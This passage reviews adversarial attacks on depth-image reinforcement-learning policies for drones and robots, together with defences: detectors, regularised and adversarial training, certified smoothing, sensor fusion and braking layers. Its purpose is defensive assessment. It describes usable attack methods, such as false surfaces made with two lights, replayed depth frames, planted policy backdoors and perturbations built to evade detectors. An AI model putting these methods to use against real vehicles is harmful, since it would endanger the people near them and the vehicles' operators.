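None of these teams perturbed the depth image of a clean reinforcement-learning policy on a real vehicle. Three searches of a large preprint archive also found no such test, but they did not cover news, company reports or the wider web, so one may exist.

Among attacks on clean policies, *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) has the input closest to a depth image. It attacks two walking policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. One of them receives 208 samples of the ground's height, along with body and joint readings. Like depth pixels, height samples describe the shape of the surroundings, but they are a list of numbers, not an image. The paper shows learned sequences of errors that make a controller fail in simulation. It keeps the errors smooth over time because real sensor errors don't constantly flip between positive and negative.

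The gap matters less for an attacker who has already compromised the software. Fan et al. and Yin et al. have shown that such an attacker can mislead clean policies on real robots, though neither team's policy used depth images.

The gap matters much more for an attacker outside the vehicle. Rathbun and colleagues showed that a real depth camera can pick up a chosen shape well enough to trigger a response planted in the policy. No one has tested on a real vehicle whether a shape or pattern of light would reliably mislead a clean policy, which has no such response.

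An assessor with access to the vehicle can run the digital half of the missing test. They would calculate a universal perturbation in the simulator and add it to the depth images before the policy receives them, with the vehicle moving slowly in a netted or padded area. They would also need the same number of runs with unaltered images, and the same number with the perturbation's signs randomized. It's best to alternate the three conditions, since battery charge and lighting can change during a session. Even if the vehicle completes 20 attacked runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%.

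The table compares the hardware tests.

| Source | Policy's input | Type of policy | Attack | Training | Moving vehicle? | Result on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rathbun and colleagues | Depth images | PPO | Physical: foam shape | Tampered | Yes, wheeled robots | Planted commands carried out; no success rate |
| Huang, Ye and colleagues | Colour images and lidar distances | PPO or TRPO | Physical: printed floor patch | Tampered | Yes, wheeled robot | 83.5% (PPO), 76.3% (TRPO); number of trials not given |
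| Fan and colleagues | Compressed camera image, speed and yaw rate | PPO-Lagrangian | Digital | Clean | Yes, wheeled robot | Left the track in 17 of 19 segments |
| Yin and colleagues | Colour images and position | Diffusion policy trained on demonstrations | Digital | Clean | Yes, wheeled robot | Reached the attacker's target in 40 of 40 trials |
| Lee and colleagues | Camera images | PPO | Physical: printed object | Clean | No, robot arm | Missed the goal in 82 of 120 trials |
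| Xie and colleagues, own drone | Camera images | Tracking network and distance rule | Physical: printed umbrella | Clean | Carried by hand | Came within 0.5 m in every test with the best patterns |
| Xie and colleagues, commercial drones | Camera images | Makers' own tracking systems | Physical: printed umbrella | Clean | Yes, drones in flight | Crashed in 0, 6 and 8 of 10 flights |

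## Detecting a perturbed depth image in flight

A digital attack leaves no visible sign outside the vehicle, so the vehicle has to detect it itself. Hickling and colleagues built two detectors for their simulated drone and describe them as the first to work in drone guidance. The better one classified about 90% of test cases correctly, but it could still raise more than one false alarm a second.

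### Measuring what each input contributed

Neither detector reads the depth image directly. Hickling and colleagues expected the perturbation to be too small for a network to recognise in the pixels, so they looked for changes in how the policy used those pixels. They measured this with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's result among its players. Here the players are the policy's inputs and the result is the turn command:

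φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the full set of inputs, S is any subset that leaves out input i, and f(S) is the command the policy would give with only the inputs in S. The formula averages the difference input i makes to the command over every order in which the inputs could be added.

Suppose a policy has two inputs, the image and the bearing to the goal. With neither, it flies straight. With the image alone it turns right at 20 degrees per second, with the bearing alone it turns left at 10, and with both it turns right at 16. The image changes the command by 20 if added first and by 26 if added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 23. The bearing's value is the average of −10 and −4, or −7. The two values add up to the actual command, 16.

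The number of subsets doubles with every extra input, so nobody could do this exactly for the drone's 163,840 pixel values. Hickling and colleagues used an approximation called DeepSHAP, which compares the current input with a set of reference inputs (30 in the first detector) and passes the differences back through the network layer by layer.

### The two detectors

The first detector turns the Shapley values into pictures:

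1. DeepSHAP calculates a value for every pixel in the policy's five frames.
2. The software gives positive and negative values different colours.
3. A convolutional network reads the five coloured pictures and returns a score from 0 to 1. Anything above 0.5 counts as an attack.

In a clean image, the large values follow the edges of the obstacle in the drone's way. A perturbation should weaken those edges and give more weight to unimportant pixels. A simpler network without convolution layers reached only 56% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

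The second detector calculates far fewer Shapley values. It splits the policy after the layers that reduce the depth frames to 48 numbers, and calculates values for only those 48. It stacks the results from ten successive steps and passes them to a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which is designed for sequences. An attack should show up as a sudden change in how the policy makes decisions.

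| Detector | Shapley values per step | Test accuracy | Time for Shapley values | Time for detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values as pictures | 163,840 | 80% | 13.33 s | 0.162 s |
| Inner-layer values over ten steps | 48 | 90% | 0.019 s | 0.001 s |

The paper's text gives about 21 seconds for the pixel values instead of 13.33. Both times are too slow to use in flight, since the drone would reach its goal or crash before the first or second result.

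To test the first detector, Hickling and colleagues flew the drone through the validation course and made a clean and an attacked version of the input at each of 1,000 steps. They trained this detector only on BIM with 20 iterations and an ε of 1, and they report no different attack settings for the tests. They trained the second detector on 15,000 clean and 15,000 attacked samples, apparently using the same attack. The detectors' reported accuracies may therefore not apply to universal perturbations or other attacks.

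A detector doesn't need to be trained on any particular attack. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) fits its detector only to the Shapley values of clean data and flags inputs whose values don't match. That detector monitors network traffic, and nobody seems to have tried the method on a depth policy.

The ten-step window is also long for these flights. Training flights averaged 16 steps, so an average flight would be more than half over before the first window was full. The attack that made the drone fail lasted five steps, and it's unclear how many of the ten steps in an attacked test window were actually attacked.

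### What 90% accuracy means in flight

Hickling and colleagues sorted the errors into false alarms and missed attacks but didn't publish the split. If the errors are evenly split, the second detector flags one clean step in ten. A full cycle consists of the policy's own calculation, the Shapley values and the detector:

0.056 + 0.019 + 0.001 = 0.076 s, or about 13.2 cycles a second

13.2 × 0.1 ≈ 1.3 false alarms a second

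The published procedure stops the drone whenever the score exceeds 0.5. At 1.5 m/s, an unattacked drone would fly for an average of 0.76 seconds before its first false alarm, covering 1.1 m of the roughly 20 m to its goal.

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the assumption that errors split evenly between false alarms and missed attacks. The detector would raise 2.6 false alarms a second if every error were a false alarm, but none if every error were a missed attack, in which case it would miss one attack in five. Hickling and colleagues suspect that their first detector mostly missed attacks that barely changed the command. The numbers fit this closely, since 20% of 2,000 test states is 400 errors, and about 390 of the 1,000 attacks would have been ineffective at the 61% success rate they measured earlier. They have not published the split, which would show whether they are right.

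Testing on equal numbers of clean and attacked states also makes alarms look more reliable than they would be in service. If an attacker perturbs one step in 1,000, and the detector catches 90% of attacked steps and flags 10% of clean ones, fewer than one alarm in 100 would be real.

One false alarm an hour is about one in every 47,000 clean steps. A test with 1,000 clean steps can't establish a rate that low. Even if the test produced no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 0.3%, or one every 25 seconds.

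*Progress Probes P²* (2026), which covers monitoring for robots that follow written instructions, defines the false-positive rate more helpfully, as the share of successful runs in which the monitor fires at any point. A detector with an independent 10% chance of flagging each clean step would fire at least once in 97% of clean 33-step runs.

### Waiting for several alarms

False alarms are likely to come in runs, so responding only after several alarms in a row helps less than it would if errors were independent, when three false alarms in a row would be rare. Two successive ten-step windows share nine steps, and each step's five frames overlap with the next step's, so whatever caused one false alarm is probably still in the window when the detector runs again.

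The table compares independent errors with a case in which each false alarm has an 80% chance of being followed by another. The 80% is illustrative because the real figure is unpublished. In both cases, the detector flags 10% of clean steps overall.

| Alarms required in a row | Average time to a false stop, independent errors | Average time to a false stop, clustered errors | Minimum delay | Distance flown at 1.5 m/s |
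|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 s | 3.4 s | 0.08 s | 0.11 m |
| 3 | 84 s | 5.6 s | 0.23 s | 0.34 m |
| 5 | 2.3 hours | 8.9 s | 0.38 s | 0.57 m |

When errors cluster, waiting for five alarms instead of one gains less than six seconds. Counting alarms only from windows that don't overlap would be better, but each window takes ten steps to fill. Three windows take 2.3 seconds, during which the drone flies 3.4 m. The drone takes only one second to cross the stretch where the attack did most of its damage.

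Waiting for three alarms in a row also lets some attacks through. If the detector catches each attacked step independently with 90% probability, this rule would miss about 13% of five-step attacks.

### Predicting the next frame

An older approach compares each incoming frame with a prediction of it. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained a network to predict the current frame of an Atari game from the previous frames and the player's actions. The policy processes both the received and the predicted frame. If the resulting action probabilities differ by more than a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and the policy acts on the predicted frame instead.

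They attacked half the frames in five games, and their method generally did better than three detectors that use one input at a time. They counted only attacks that changed the policy's action, whereas Hickling and colleagues counted every attacked state, so the results aren't comparable.

The method depends on accurate prediction. In Pong, detection got worse when Lin and colleagues used less well-trained predictors, and they expected difficulty outside controlled settings. Depth images should be easier to predict than colour ones because lighting and surface colour matter less. Given the drone's motion, the software can calculate where most of the measured surfaces should appear next, but it can't predict surfaces that were hidden, such as those behind a pillar.

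Lin and colleagues also assumed that a perturbation designed to fool the policy would have little effect on the predictor. This seems doubtful for a universal perturbation, which is in every frame the predictor receives. The predictor might reproduce it, and the two commands would then agree. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) describes attacks aimed directly at the predictor, in which small image changes make it predict from a situation the robot isn't in. In their survey, Liu and colleagues call the resulting danger a "predictive safety illusion", in which a confident but wrong prediction makes an unsafe action look safe.

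Newer predictors can forecast further ahead. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) predicts 16 steps of a simulated moon landing from images. When an outside force pushed the lander sideways, the outcome clearly diverged from the prediction. Detecting such disturbances is useful for safety, but a gust of wind could set off the same alarm as an attack.

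### Newer detectors for policies

How well a detector works depends heavily on the type of disturbance. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on another simulated lander, whose policy receives eight numbers instead of images. It reports AUROC, the probability that a disturbed step gets a higher anomaly score than a clean one, where 0.5 is chance. The best detector scored 0.999 for random noise but only 0.697 for delayed readings.

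Delayed readings are hard to detect because each image is a normal but outdated observation. If an attacker replayed depth frames from ten cycles earlier to a vehicle flying in a straight line at 1.5 m/s, every obstacle ahead would appear 1.1 m farther away than it was.

Mittag and colleagues also tested CUSUM, a standard method that adds up small deviations until the total crosses a threshold, rather than counting alarms. It averaged 0.495, compared with 0.874 for their best detector overall, which predicts the next state from the current state and action.

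*PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) detects backdoors by fitting a statistical model to a policy's clean runs and flagging steps where the model's uncertainty rises. The method needs neither the policy's weights nor an example of the trigger, so the owner of a policy like Rathbun and colleagues' could use something similar. Its average AUROC across seven games was about 0.86 for each of two kinds of backdoor, well short of what a vehicle would need if it stopped at every alarm.

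*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (Wang, Xu and Li, 2026) presents an attack detector for robot arms that follow written instructions. The detector uses the joint sensors to calculate where the arm should appear in the camera image, then checks whether the policy's image features place it there. It needs no examples of attacks, and it outperformed the existing detectors in the paper's comparison. A drone's forward camera usually doesn't show the drone itself, so this check would need a reference other than the vehicle's own body.

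Other monitors detect signs of failure, whatever the cause. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts the risk of the action a robot is about to take, but it needs failed runs to train on. Sentinel, described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), needs only successful runs. It checks whether a policy's successive plans agree, so it doesn't suit a drone policy that outputs one command at a time.

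### Attackers who know about the detector

Hickling and colleagues didn't test an attacker who tries to evade detection, and Lin and colleagues left this as an open problem. An attacker with a copy of the detector could look for perturbations that change the command while keeping its score below 0.5.

In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) set a detector to a 3% false-positive rate. It caught ordinary attacks almost every time, but rarely caught attacks constrained to stay statistically close to normal observations. The tasks were simple simulations without images, so the result may not carry over to depth images.

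Attacks designed to avoid detection can do less damage. Wang and colleagues tried two such attacks against their own detector, and both became less effective at disrupting the robot. This is encouraging, but two attempts by the detector's own developers are a limited test.

Detection is hard to guarantee. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) proves that its explanations will reveal altered inputs if the attacker alters only a limited number of them, but FGSM changes nearly every pixel. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees detection with few false alarms if the defender has a certain information advantage, but only as the observation time grows without limit, and a drone near a pillar has about a second.

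### Would a coarse false obstacle set off the alarm?

A detector that has learned only what fine noise looks like would probably miss a false pillar. Hickling and colleagues' first detector relies on the policy giving less weight to edges, but a false pillar also has edges, and the policy would presumably use them as it uses those of a real pillar. The second detector might register the sudden appearance of a false pillar, but real ones also appear suddenly when a drone turns.

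In *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that an anomaly detector rated realistic changes to a scene's content as more normal than fine noise.

Detectors that compare the whole view with normal runs may be better at catching large, unfamiliar changes. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) measures how far the current camera image is from its nearest match among images of normal runs, to catch problems such as a blocked camera. A large hole in a depth image might also stand out. But real depth images often contain holes, so the normal runs must be recorded with the real sensor, or the detector could raise an alarm on most flights.

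### What to do after an alarm

Hickling and colleagues acknowledge that their drone has no real recourse after detecting an attack. The simplest response is to stop. A drone that brakes at 2 m/s² needs 0.56 m to stop from 1.5 m/s, or 0.9 m if it waits for three alarms before braking. From 5 m/s, it needs 7.4 m, including the same delay.

Stopping also gives some attackers what they want. Franzmeyer and colleagues gave the attacker no credit for episodes in which the detector raised an alarm. This makes sense if the attacker wants to cause a crash, but not if the attacker wants to stop a delivery. An attacker who can set off the alarm repeatedly can hold a drone in a hover until its battery runs low, without misleading the policy.

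Slowing down is a milder response, so it suits a detector with many false alarms. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter and gives the detector more time before the next obstacle. But slowing down also keeps the vehicle in the attacker's range longer, which helps an attacker who has to keep a light aimed at the camera.

Lin and colleagues' policies kept playing using predicted frames, and kept much of their score even when a large share of frames were attacked. On a drone, a predicted frame can't show a person who has just stepped into the flight path. If the attack continues, the software also has no clean frame to predict from.

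Switching to another sensor works only if that sensor is trustworthy. A drone that ignores its depth image and flies toward its goal by GPS becomes more exposed to the false signals that Jung and colleagues used. An attacker could crudely disturb the depth camera to set off the alarm, then steer the drone by falsifying its position. Learning from the new conditions is also risky. The robot in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) adapts when its prediction errors are large, so under attack it could adapt to false data.

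A late alarm may not help much, however the drone responds to it. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) distinguishes the wrong actions a robot takes during an attack from its reduced ability to recover afterwards. By the time the alarm goes off, the drone may already have turned toward an obstacle it was about to pass.

A vehicle with an unreliable detector should probably slow down at the first alarm and stop only if the alarms continue. The assessor should test the detector and the response together, including in runs where the attacker tries only to set off the alarm, and count every mission that ends in an unnecessary stop as a failure.

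## Making the policy and its sensing harder to mislead

A late alarm matters less if the attack barely changes the policy's commands, or if another system on the vehicle can override them. The right defence depends on what the attacker can reach. For example, a lens hood won't stop software from rewriting the image in memory, and a policy trained to ignore small pixel errors is still vulnerable to a false wall.

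### Training against small pixel changes

Developers have long used adversarial training on image classifiers: they attack the network while it learns, so that it also learns from the perturbed images. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, found that copying this method into reinforcement learning often left policies worse off. They proposed an alternative, based on a model they call a state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds an attacker, ν, to the usual cycle:

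a ~ π( a | ν(s) ), with ν(s) in B(s)

s′ ~ p( s′ | s, a )

The vehicle is in state s, but the policy receives ν(s), which the attacker picks from B(s), the set of observations within the perturbation budget. The policy chooses its action a based on this false observation. The next state, s′, depends on a and the true state s, because the attacker hasn't moved any obstacles.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved a limit on the damage:

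largest loss of expected reward ≤ α · D

D is the largest difference that any allowed perturbation makes to the policy's action probabilities, from 0 (none) to 1 (no overlap), and α is a constant that depends on the task. The limit is very loose. If each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, α is about 19,800 times the largest reward for a single step. No policy could lose more than 200 times that reward, so an operator learns something new from the formula only when D is below about 1%. The formula still gives developers a reason to keep D small.

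They do this with a regulariser, an extra penalty in training. For a DDPG policy like the one on Hickling and colleagues' drone, it is:

penalty = κ · Σ over s of max over ŝ in B(s) of ‖π(s) − π(ŝ)‖

For each recorded observation s, the training program searches for the perturbed version ŝ within the budget that changes the command most. It then adjusts the weights to reduce that change, and κ sets how much this reduction counts relative to the ordinary reward. For example, if the clean image produces a right turn of 20 degrees per second and the worst perturbed image produces a left turn of 25, the change to be reduced is 45 degrees per second.

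The budget needs to be chosen carefully for depth images. With a budget of 20 steps in an 8-bit image that spans 100 m, B(s) includes an image in which a pillar at 1.5 m appears at 9.3 m. Penalising the difference between the policy's commands for the original and altered images would train the drone to ignore nearby pillars. The regulariser can therefore protect only against changes smaller than the ones the policy has to react to.

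The table shows some DDPG results on simulated walking and hopping robots. Each cell gives the average reward without an attack, then under the strongest of five attacks.

| Simulated robot | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, every step attacked | Regularised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,487 → 142 | 1,082 → −52 | 2,186 → 2,007 |
| Hopper | 3,302 → 606 | 973 → 24 | 3,068 → 1,609 |
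| Walker2d | 1,870 → 790 | 462 → 302 | 3,318 → 1,210 |

Adversarial training lowered rewards both with and without an attack for all three robots. A milder version that attacked half the steps did little better under attack. Its reported rewards without an attack are identical to those for ordinary training, probably because of a copying error, so its effect on normal performance is unknown.

The attackers had full access to the finished policies, which makes this a fair test of the defence. But the robot policies' inputs were lists of numbers describing the robot's body, and the only image tests were four Atari games with an attack budget of 1/255. In Pong, an ordinary policy's score fell from a perfect 21 to the minimum of −21 under attack. An adversarially trained policy scored 10.1 without an attack and also fell to −21 under attack. The regularised policies scored much higher under attack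 in most of the games.

A follow-up, *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), trains the policy in alternation with an attacker that is also a learned policy. The basic options for defence have changed little since. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists regularisation, training under active attack and certified robustness among the existing defences against altered observations, but its own work addresses altered motor commands.

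### Newer tests of both methods

Fan and colleagues, whose attack drove a small robot off its track, also tested it in simulation on defended policies. They report each attack's "cost", which is roughly the number of steps per episode in which the vehicle breaks a safety rule, such as crossing a boundary or exceeding a speed limit. Episodes last up to 300 steps, so a cost of 96.8 means the vehicle breaks the rule for about a third of a full episode.

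| How the policy was trained | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial training, two versions | 65.1–66.6 | 29.1–43.2 | 108.2–210.3 |
| Training with random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Regularised, best version | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Regularised, two other versions | 31.3–56.1 | 13.8–15.3 | 28.6; the other barely did the task even without an attack |

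Regularisation reduced the cost on every task. Adversarial training helped somewhat on CarCircle but made results on DroneRun worse. It protected well against random noise on CarCircle, so a developer who tested only with noise would have thought the defence worked.

Regularisation reduced the reward earned on DroneRun without an attack from 1,137 to 553. Part of the improvement in safety may come from slower flight, since DroneRun's rules include a speed limit. Slower driving did help in another task, CarRun. Policies trained with a different algorithm drove more slowly, earned 7% to 15% less reward and broke no rules under the same attack at budgets up to 0.1.

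Fan and colleagues refitted the attacker's models to each defended policy but didn't design a new attack to defeat the regulariser. With full access to the policy's weights, the attacker raised the best CarCircle result from 0.8 to 7.5. They tested only one trained policy per defence and task, so luck in training could explain some of the differences. They didn't test the defences on images or on the real robot.

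Adversarial training has worked on hardware in one case. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, a learned attacker made an ANYmal robot fall by sending it bad steering commands and adding errors of up to 3 degrees to its measured orientation. The researchers then trained the walking policy further, with a 5% chance of facing a learned attacker that could also push the robot. After this training, new attackers could not make the robot fall, even with errors of up to 5 degrees, and its accuracy in following speed commands hardly changed.

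Attacks made up only a small share of the training, which may explain why it succeeded where Zhang, Chen and colleagues' adversarial training failed. They attacked half or all of the training steps, and *Rethinking Robustness Assessment* warns that too many attacks make a policy overcautious. Another possible reason is that the ANYmal policy could already walk well before it was attacked. However, the attack didn't alter the robot's height measurements, so the result doesn't show that the same training would protect a policy against attacks on depth images.

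A simpler experiment in the same paper shows the main weakness of adversarial training, which is that it may not protect against attacks that weren't used in training. The researchers trained a simulated robot to withstand pushes from one side, but a new attacker then knocked it over from the other. A depth policy trained against FGSM could similarly remain vulnerable to a universal perturbation.

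### What a certificate guarantees

A policy that survives every attack tried so far may still fail against the next one. Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, offer a mathematical guarantee instead, using randomised smoothing. The method adds random noise to many copies of the current observation, runs the network on each and averages the results. It suits policies that choose from a fixed list of actions by estimating the total reward each would bring. If a₁ is the action with the highest average estimate and a₂ the runner-up, no perturbation smaller than r can change the choice:

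r = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ]

σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and q₁ and q₂ are the two average estimates, rescaled so that the lowest possible reward is 0 and the highest is 1. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a fraction p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1.

As an example, suppose a drone chooses between several fixed turns, the noise is 0.1 on pixel values from 0 to 1, and the two best turns have rescaled estimates of 0.8 and 0.6:

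r = 0.05 × (0.842 − 0.253) ≈ 0.029

This limit applies to the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes across the whole image. On a 60 × 80 image with a 5 m depth scale, an attacker could change the depth at every pixel by 2 mm, or at a single pixel by 15 cm, without changing the drone's turn. An FGSM attack that changes every pixel by one 8-bit step, or 2 cm, is nine times the limit.

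Even 0.029 is optimistic, because it holds only if the averages are exact. With 1,000 noisy copies and 99.9% confidence in each estimate, allowing for sampling error reduces it to about 0.012. More noise increases r directly but also brings the two estimates closer together, which reduces r.

The guarantee covers any attacker within the limit, even one who knows everything about the defence. But it only means that the attack won't change the turn, which may already have been a bad one. Wu, Li and colleagues can also calculate a minimum total reward for an episode under attack. They tested the method on two Atari games, a simulated highway and a pole-balancing task, without depth images. The formula doesn't cover a DDPG drone, whose turn command can take any value in a range. Running the network 1,000 times per command, one run after another, would also take 50 seconds on Hickling and colleagues'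 drone, though a graphics processor could do many runs at once.

### Why a pixel budget doesn't cover a false obstacle

Suppose an attacker makes a tenth of the same 60 × 80 image read 1 m instead of 4 m. Each of those 480 pixels changes by 0.6, so the total change is:

0.6 × √480 ≈ 13

That is about 450 times the certified limit of 0.029. The certificate doesn't apply that far beyond its limit, so the policy may cope or it may crash. The same is true of a policy regularised with a budget of a few centimetres.

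A bigger budget can't solve this. If the false surface produces exactly the same depth image as a real obstacle, any policy that ignores the false surface will also ignore the obstacle. The vehicle needs other information to tell them apart, such as a second sensor, earlier images or a map. Zhou and colleagues likewise rule out the usual robust networks as a defence against their two-light attack, because the attack falls outside the limits those networks are designed for.

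### Training with missing depth and a second image

Missing depth is easier to handle than false depth because the software can usually detect which pixels are invalid. Sawant and colleagues' drone policy, which flew down a corridor with much of its depth image degraded, also uses a greyscale image. One network compresses both images into 64 numbers, and a second network rebuilds the complete depth image from them. During training, the researchers blanked out patches in half the depth images, covering 20–50% of each, so the first network learned to use the greyscale image to fill the gaps. The policy receives the 64 numbers, the drone's motion and the direction of the goal.

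They compared it in simulation with the older depth-only policy. The "half missing" columns show runs in which square patches of invalid depth covered half the image.

| Obstacles in the room | Clean depth: older policy | Clean depth: new policy | Half missing: older policy | Half missing: new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.95% | 91.05% | 0.28% | 86.02% |
| 10 | 91.02% | 78.10% | 0.04% | 68.10% |
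| 20 | 74.84% | 66.93% | 0.00% | 32.79% |

The new policy reached its goal far more often than the older one when depth was missing, but 8 to 14 percentage points less often when depth was available. With clean depth and no obstacles, it crashed in 8.5% of runs, compared with 0.05% for the older policy. Sawant and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to compressing two images into the same 64 numbers.

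With 20 obstacles and half the depth data missing, the new policy crashed in 61% of runs and the older one in 53%. The older policy crashed less mostly because it more often ran out of time before reaching its goal. An operator who worries more about collisions than late deliveries should therefore look at the crash rate as well as the success rate.

The comparison also changes two things at once, because the new policy uses a greyscale image and was trained with patches of missing depth, while the older one did without both. Training a depth-only policy with the same patches would have shown how much the greyscale image adds. If most of the benefit comes from the patches, an operator could get that much without adding another camera.

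On the real quadrotor, the new policy flew past five or six large panels to a goal 24 m away in all seven flights, averaging about 1.2 m/s. The researchers didn't fly the older policy for comparison. Seven successes in seven flights are still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 35%.

These tests included no attacker, and the greyscale image was always intact. Bright lights aimed at the drone could easily spoil both the greyscale and depth images. A false surface with plausible depth values is also a different problem from a gap in the depth image, because nothing marks its pixels as invalid.

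### Agreement between sensors and over time

Zhou and colleagues consider combining several kinds of sensor the most effective countermeasure to their attack. They haven't tested this with lidar. The benefit depends on what the vehicle does when its sensors disagree:

| Rule | To hide a real obstacle, the attacker must fool | To stop the vehicle with a false one, the attacker must fool |
|---|---|---|
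| Treat a surface as real if either sensor detects it | Both sensors | One sensor |
| Treat a surface as real only if both sensors detect it | One sensor | Both sensors |

The first rule is safer for most vehicles because an unnecessary stop usually does less harm than a collision. But it also lets an attacker stop the vehicle on purpose, as Zhou and colleagues point out. The rule has to operate outside the policy's network, because the network on the backdoored TurtleBot3 ignored correct lidar readings.

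A vehicle with one depth sensor can still check whether surfaces approach as fast as its own motion implies. The near surface created by the two-light attack doesn't. With the lights 1 m apart and the drone's lenses 12 cm apart, Zhou and colleagues' geometry puts it at:

false depth = distance to lights × 0.12 / (0.12 + 1) ≈ 0.11 × distance to lights

As the drone flies from 8 m to 7 m from the lights, the false surface moves from 0.86 m to 0.75 m, only 11 cm closer. A program that tracks the drone's speed could flag this. But a person walking ahead of the drone would also get closer more slowly than the drone's speed implies, and at 0.86 m a drone can't wait a full second before deciding whether to brake. The check would therefore be more useful for ending a false stop than for preventing one. Nobody seems to have tested it against this attack.

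Zhou and colleagues also discuss cheaper measures:

- Software could look for overexposed pixels, since the lights saturate the image. They didn't test this, and the sun or a bright lamp would presumably also set it off.
- Polarising film on the lens filtered out glare from the sun, but it can't remove lens flare or the glare of lights aimed directly at the camera.
- A lens hood reduces flare from lights outside the camera's view. It doesn't stop lights within the view, and it narrows what the camera can see.

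### Tampered software and simulators

Shen and colleagues propose that a secure chip in the sensor sign each measurement as it is taken, together with a counter that only goes up. They propose this because ordinary message signing happens too late to catch an image that malicious code has already altered. With the chip, an attacker with ordinary user privileges could not forge an image or replay an old one. Shen and colleagues haven't built this design, and it requires new sensor hardware. The policy's computer would also have to check the signature in a place that the attacker's code can't reach. A false surface made with lights would still get a valid signature, because the sensor did measure it.

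Publishing deliberately corrupted driving logs does not reliably protect a policy against an attacker who uses them to build a substitute policy. In Fan and colleagues' simulations, corrupting the logs weakened the attack on one task but made it up to 25 times as damaging on another.

An operator should get the training simulator from a source they can verify and compare its files with the publisher's checksums. A checksum can't reveal tampering by the publisher, so it's also worth replaying a sample of the recorded commands in a second simulator. The tampered simulator in Rathbun and colleagues' study replaced some of the policy's commands with random ones, so the robot should end up in a different place in each simulator. Even untampered simulators will never match exactly, though, and this check has apparently not been tried.

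### A layer that can overrule the policy

The safety layer on the drone of Hickling and colleagues used a simple rule. For an obstacle at an angle θ from straight ahead, the push added to the turn command is:

push = 3 − 3 · tan(θ/2), directed away from the obstacle

The policy's own turn command runs from −1.5 to 1.5. An obstacle almost straight ahead therefore produces a push twice as strong as the policy's hardest turn, and any obstacle within about 53 degrees of straight ahead produces one strong enough to cancel that turn. The push falls to zero at 90 degrees. Only nearby obstacles produce a push, within 3 m according to the equation and 5 m according to the text.

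Without an attack, the layer raised the completion rate from 80% to 97%, so such a rule can correct many of a policy's ordinary mistakes. But the layer relied on known obstacle positions and was off during the attack, so the result doesn't show that it would have protected the drone.

A real vehicle rarely has a perfect map, so its safety layer needs a sensor, preferably a sonar or lidar that the policy doesn't use. The layer can simply brake when the nearest surface ahead is closer than the stopping distance.

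stopping distance = v² / (2a) + v · t

Here v is the speed, a the braking rate and t the delay before braking starts. With a braking rate of 2 m/s² and a delay of 0.1 seconds, a sensor reliable only up to 3 m would limit the drone to about 3.3 m/s, before any safety margin.

This layer works equally well whether a bad command comes from perturbed pixels, a backdoor or poor training. It can't help if the second sensor misses the obstacle, or if another vehicle hits the drone from the side. An attacker can also use it against the operator, as shown by the DJI drone that braked for two lights.

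### Costs and tests

| Defence | What it is meant to stop | Main cost | Tested on depth images? | Tested on hardware? | Tested against an attacker who knows of it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-adversarial regularisation | Small changes to many inputs | Sometimes much lower normal performance | No | No | Yes, attackers with the policy's weights |
| Adversarial training | Attacks like those used in training | Can ruin training | No | Yes, a walking robot | Yes, newly trained attackers |
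| Randomised smoothing | Any change within a small limit | Many network runs per command | No | No | The guarantee covers such attackers |
| Missing-depth training with a greyscale image | Gaps in the depth image | 8–14 points of normal success | Yes | Yes, seven flights | No |
| Second type of depth sensor | False or missing surfaces | Price, weight and unnecessary stops | Not with a learned policy | Not against the two-light attack | No |
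| Signing in the sensor | Images altered after capture | New sensor hardware | No | No | No |
| Independent safety layer | Any bad command near an obstacle | A second sensor and unnecessary stops | Yes, with a depth policy and known obstacle positions | No | No |

### An order of priority

1. Secure the software and the command link. Attackers inside the software have taken over real robots completely, and no amount of training protects a policy whose commands they can replace. Turning on the message signing and authentication that PX4 and ROS 2 already offer costs little compared with retraining a policy.

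2. Add an independent braking layer and set the top speed to suit its sensor. It deals with ordinary failures, which are certain to happen, as well as attacks, which may not. The evidence under attack is missing, so the operator should test the layer with deliberately bad commands.

3. Train the policy with the gaps and errors that its own sensor produces. Real depth cameras lose pixels every day, and an older policy without this training was almost useless with half its image missing. This is the only defence in the table with real flights on depth images behind it. The operator should check that the crash rate on clean images hasn't risen too far.

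4. If strangers can get close to the vehicle's route, add checks between sensors and over time. A vehicle in a locked warehouse has less need of them than a delivery drone.

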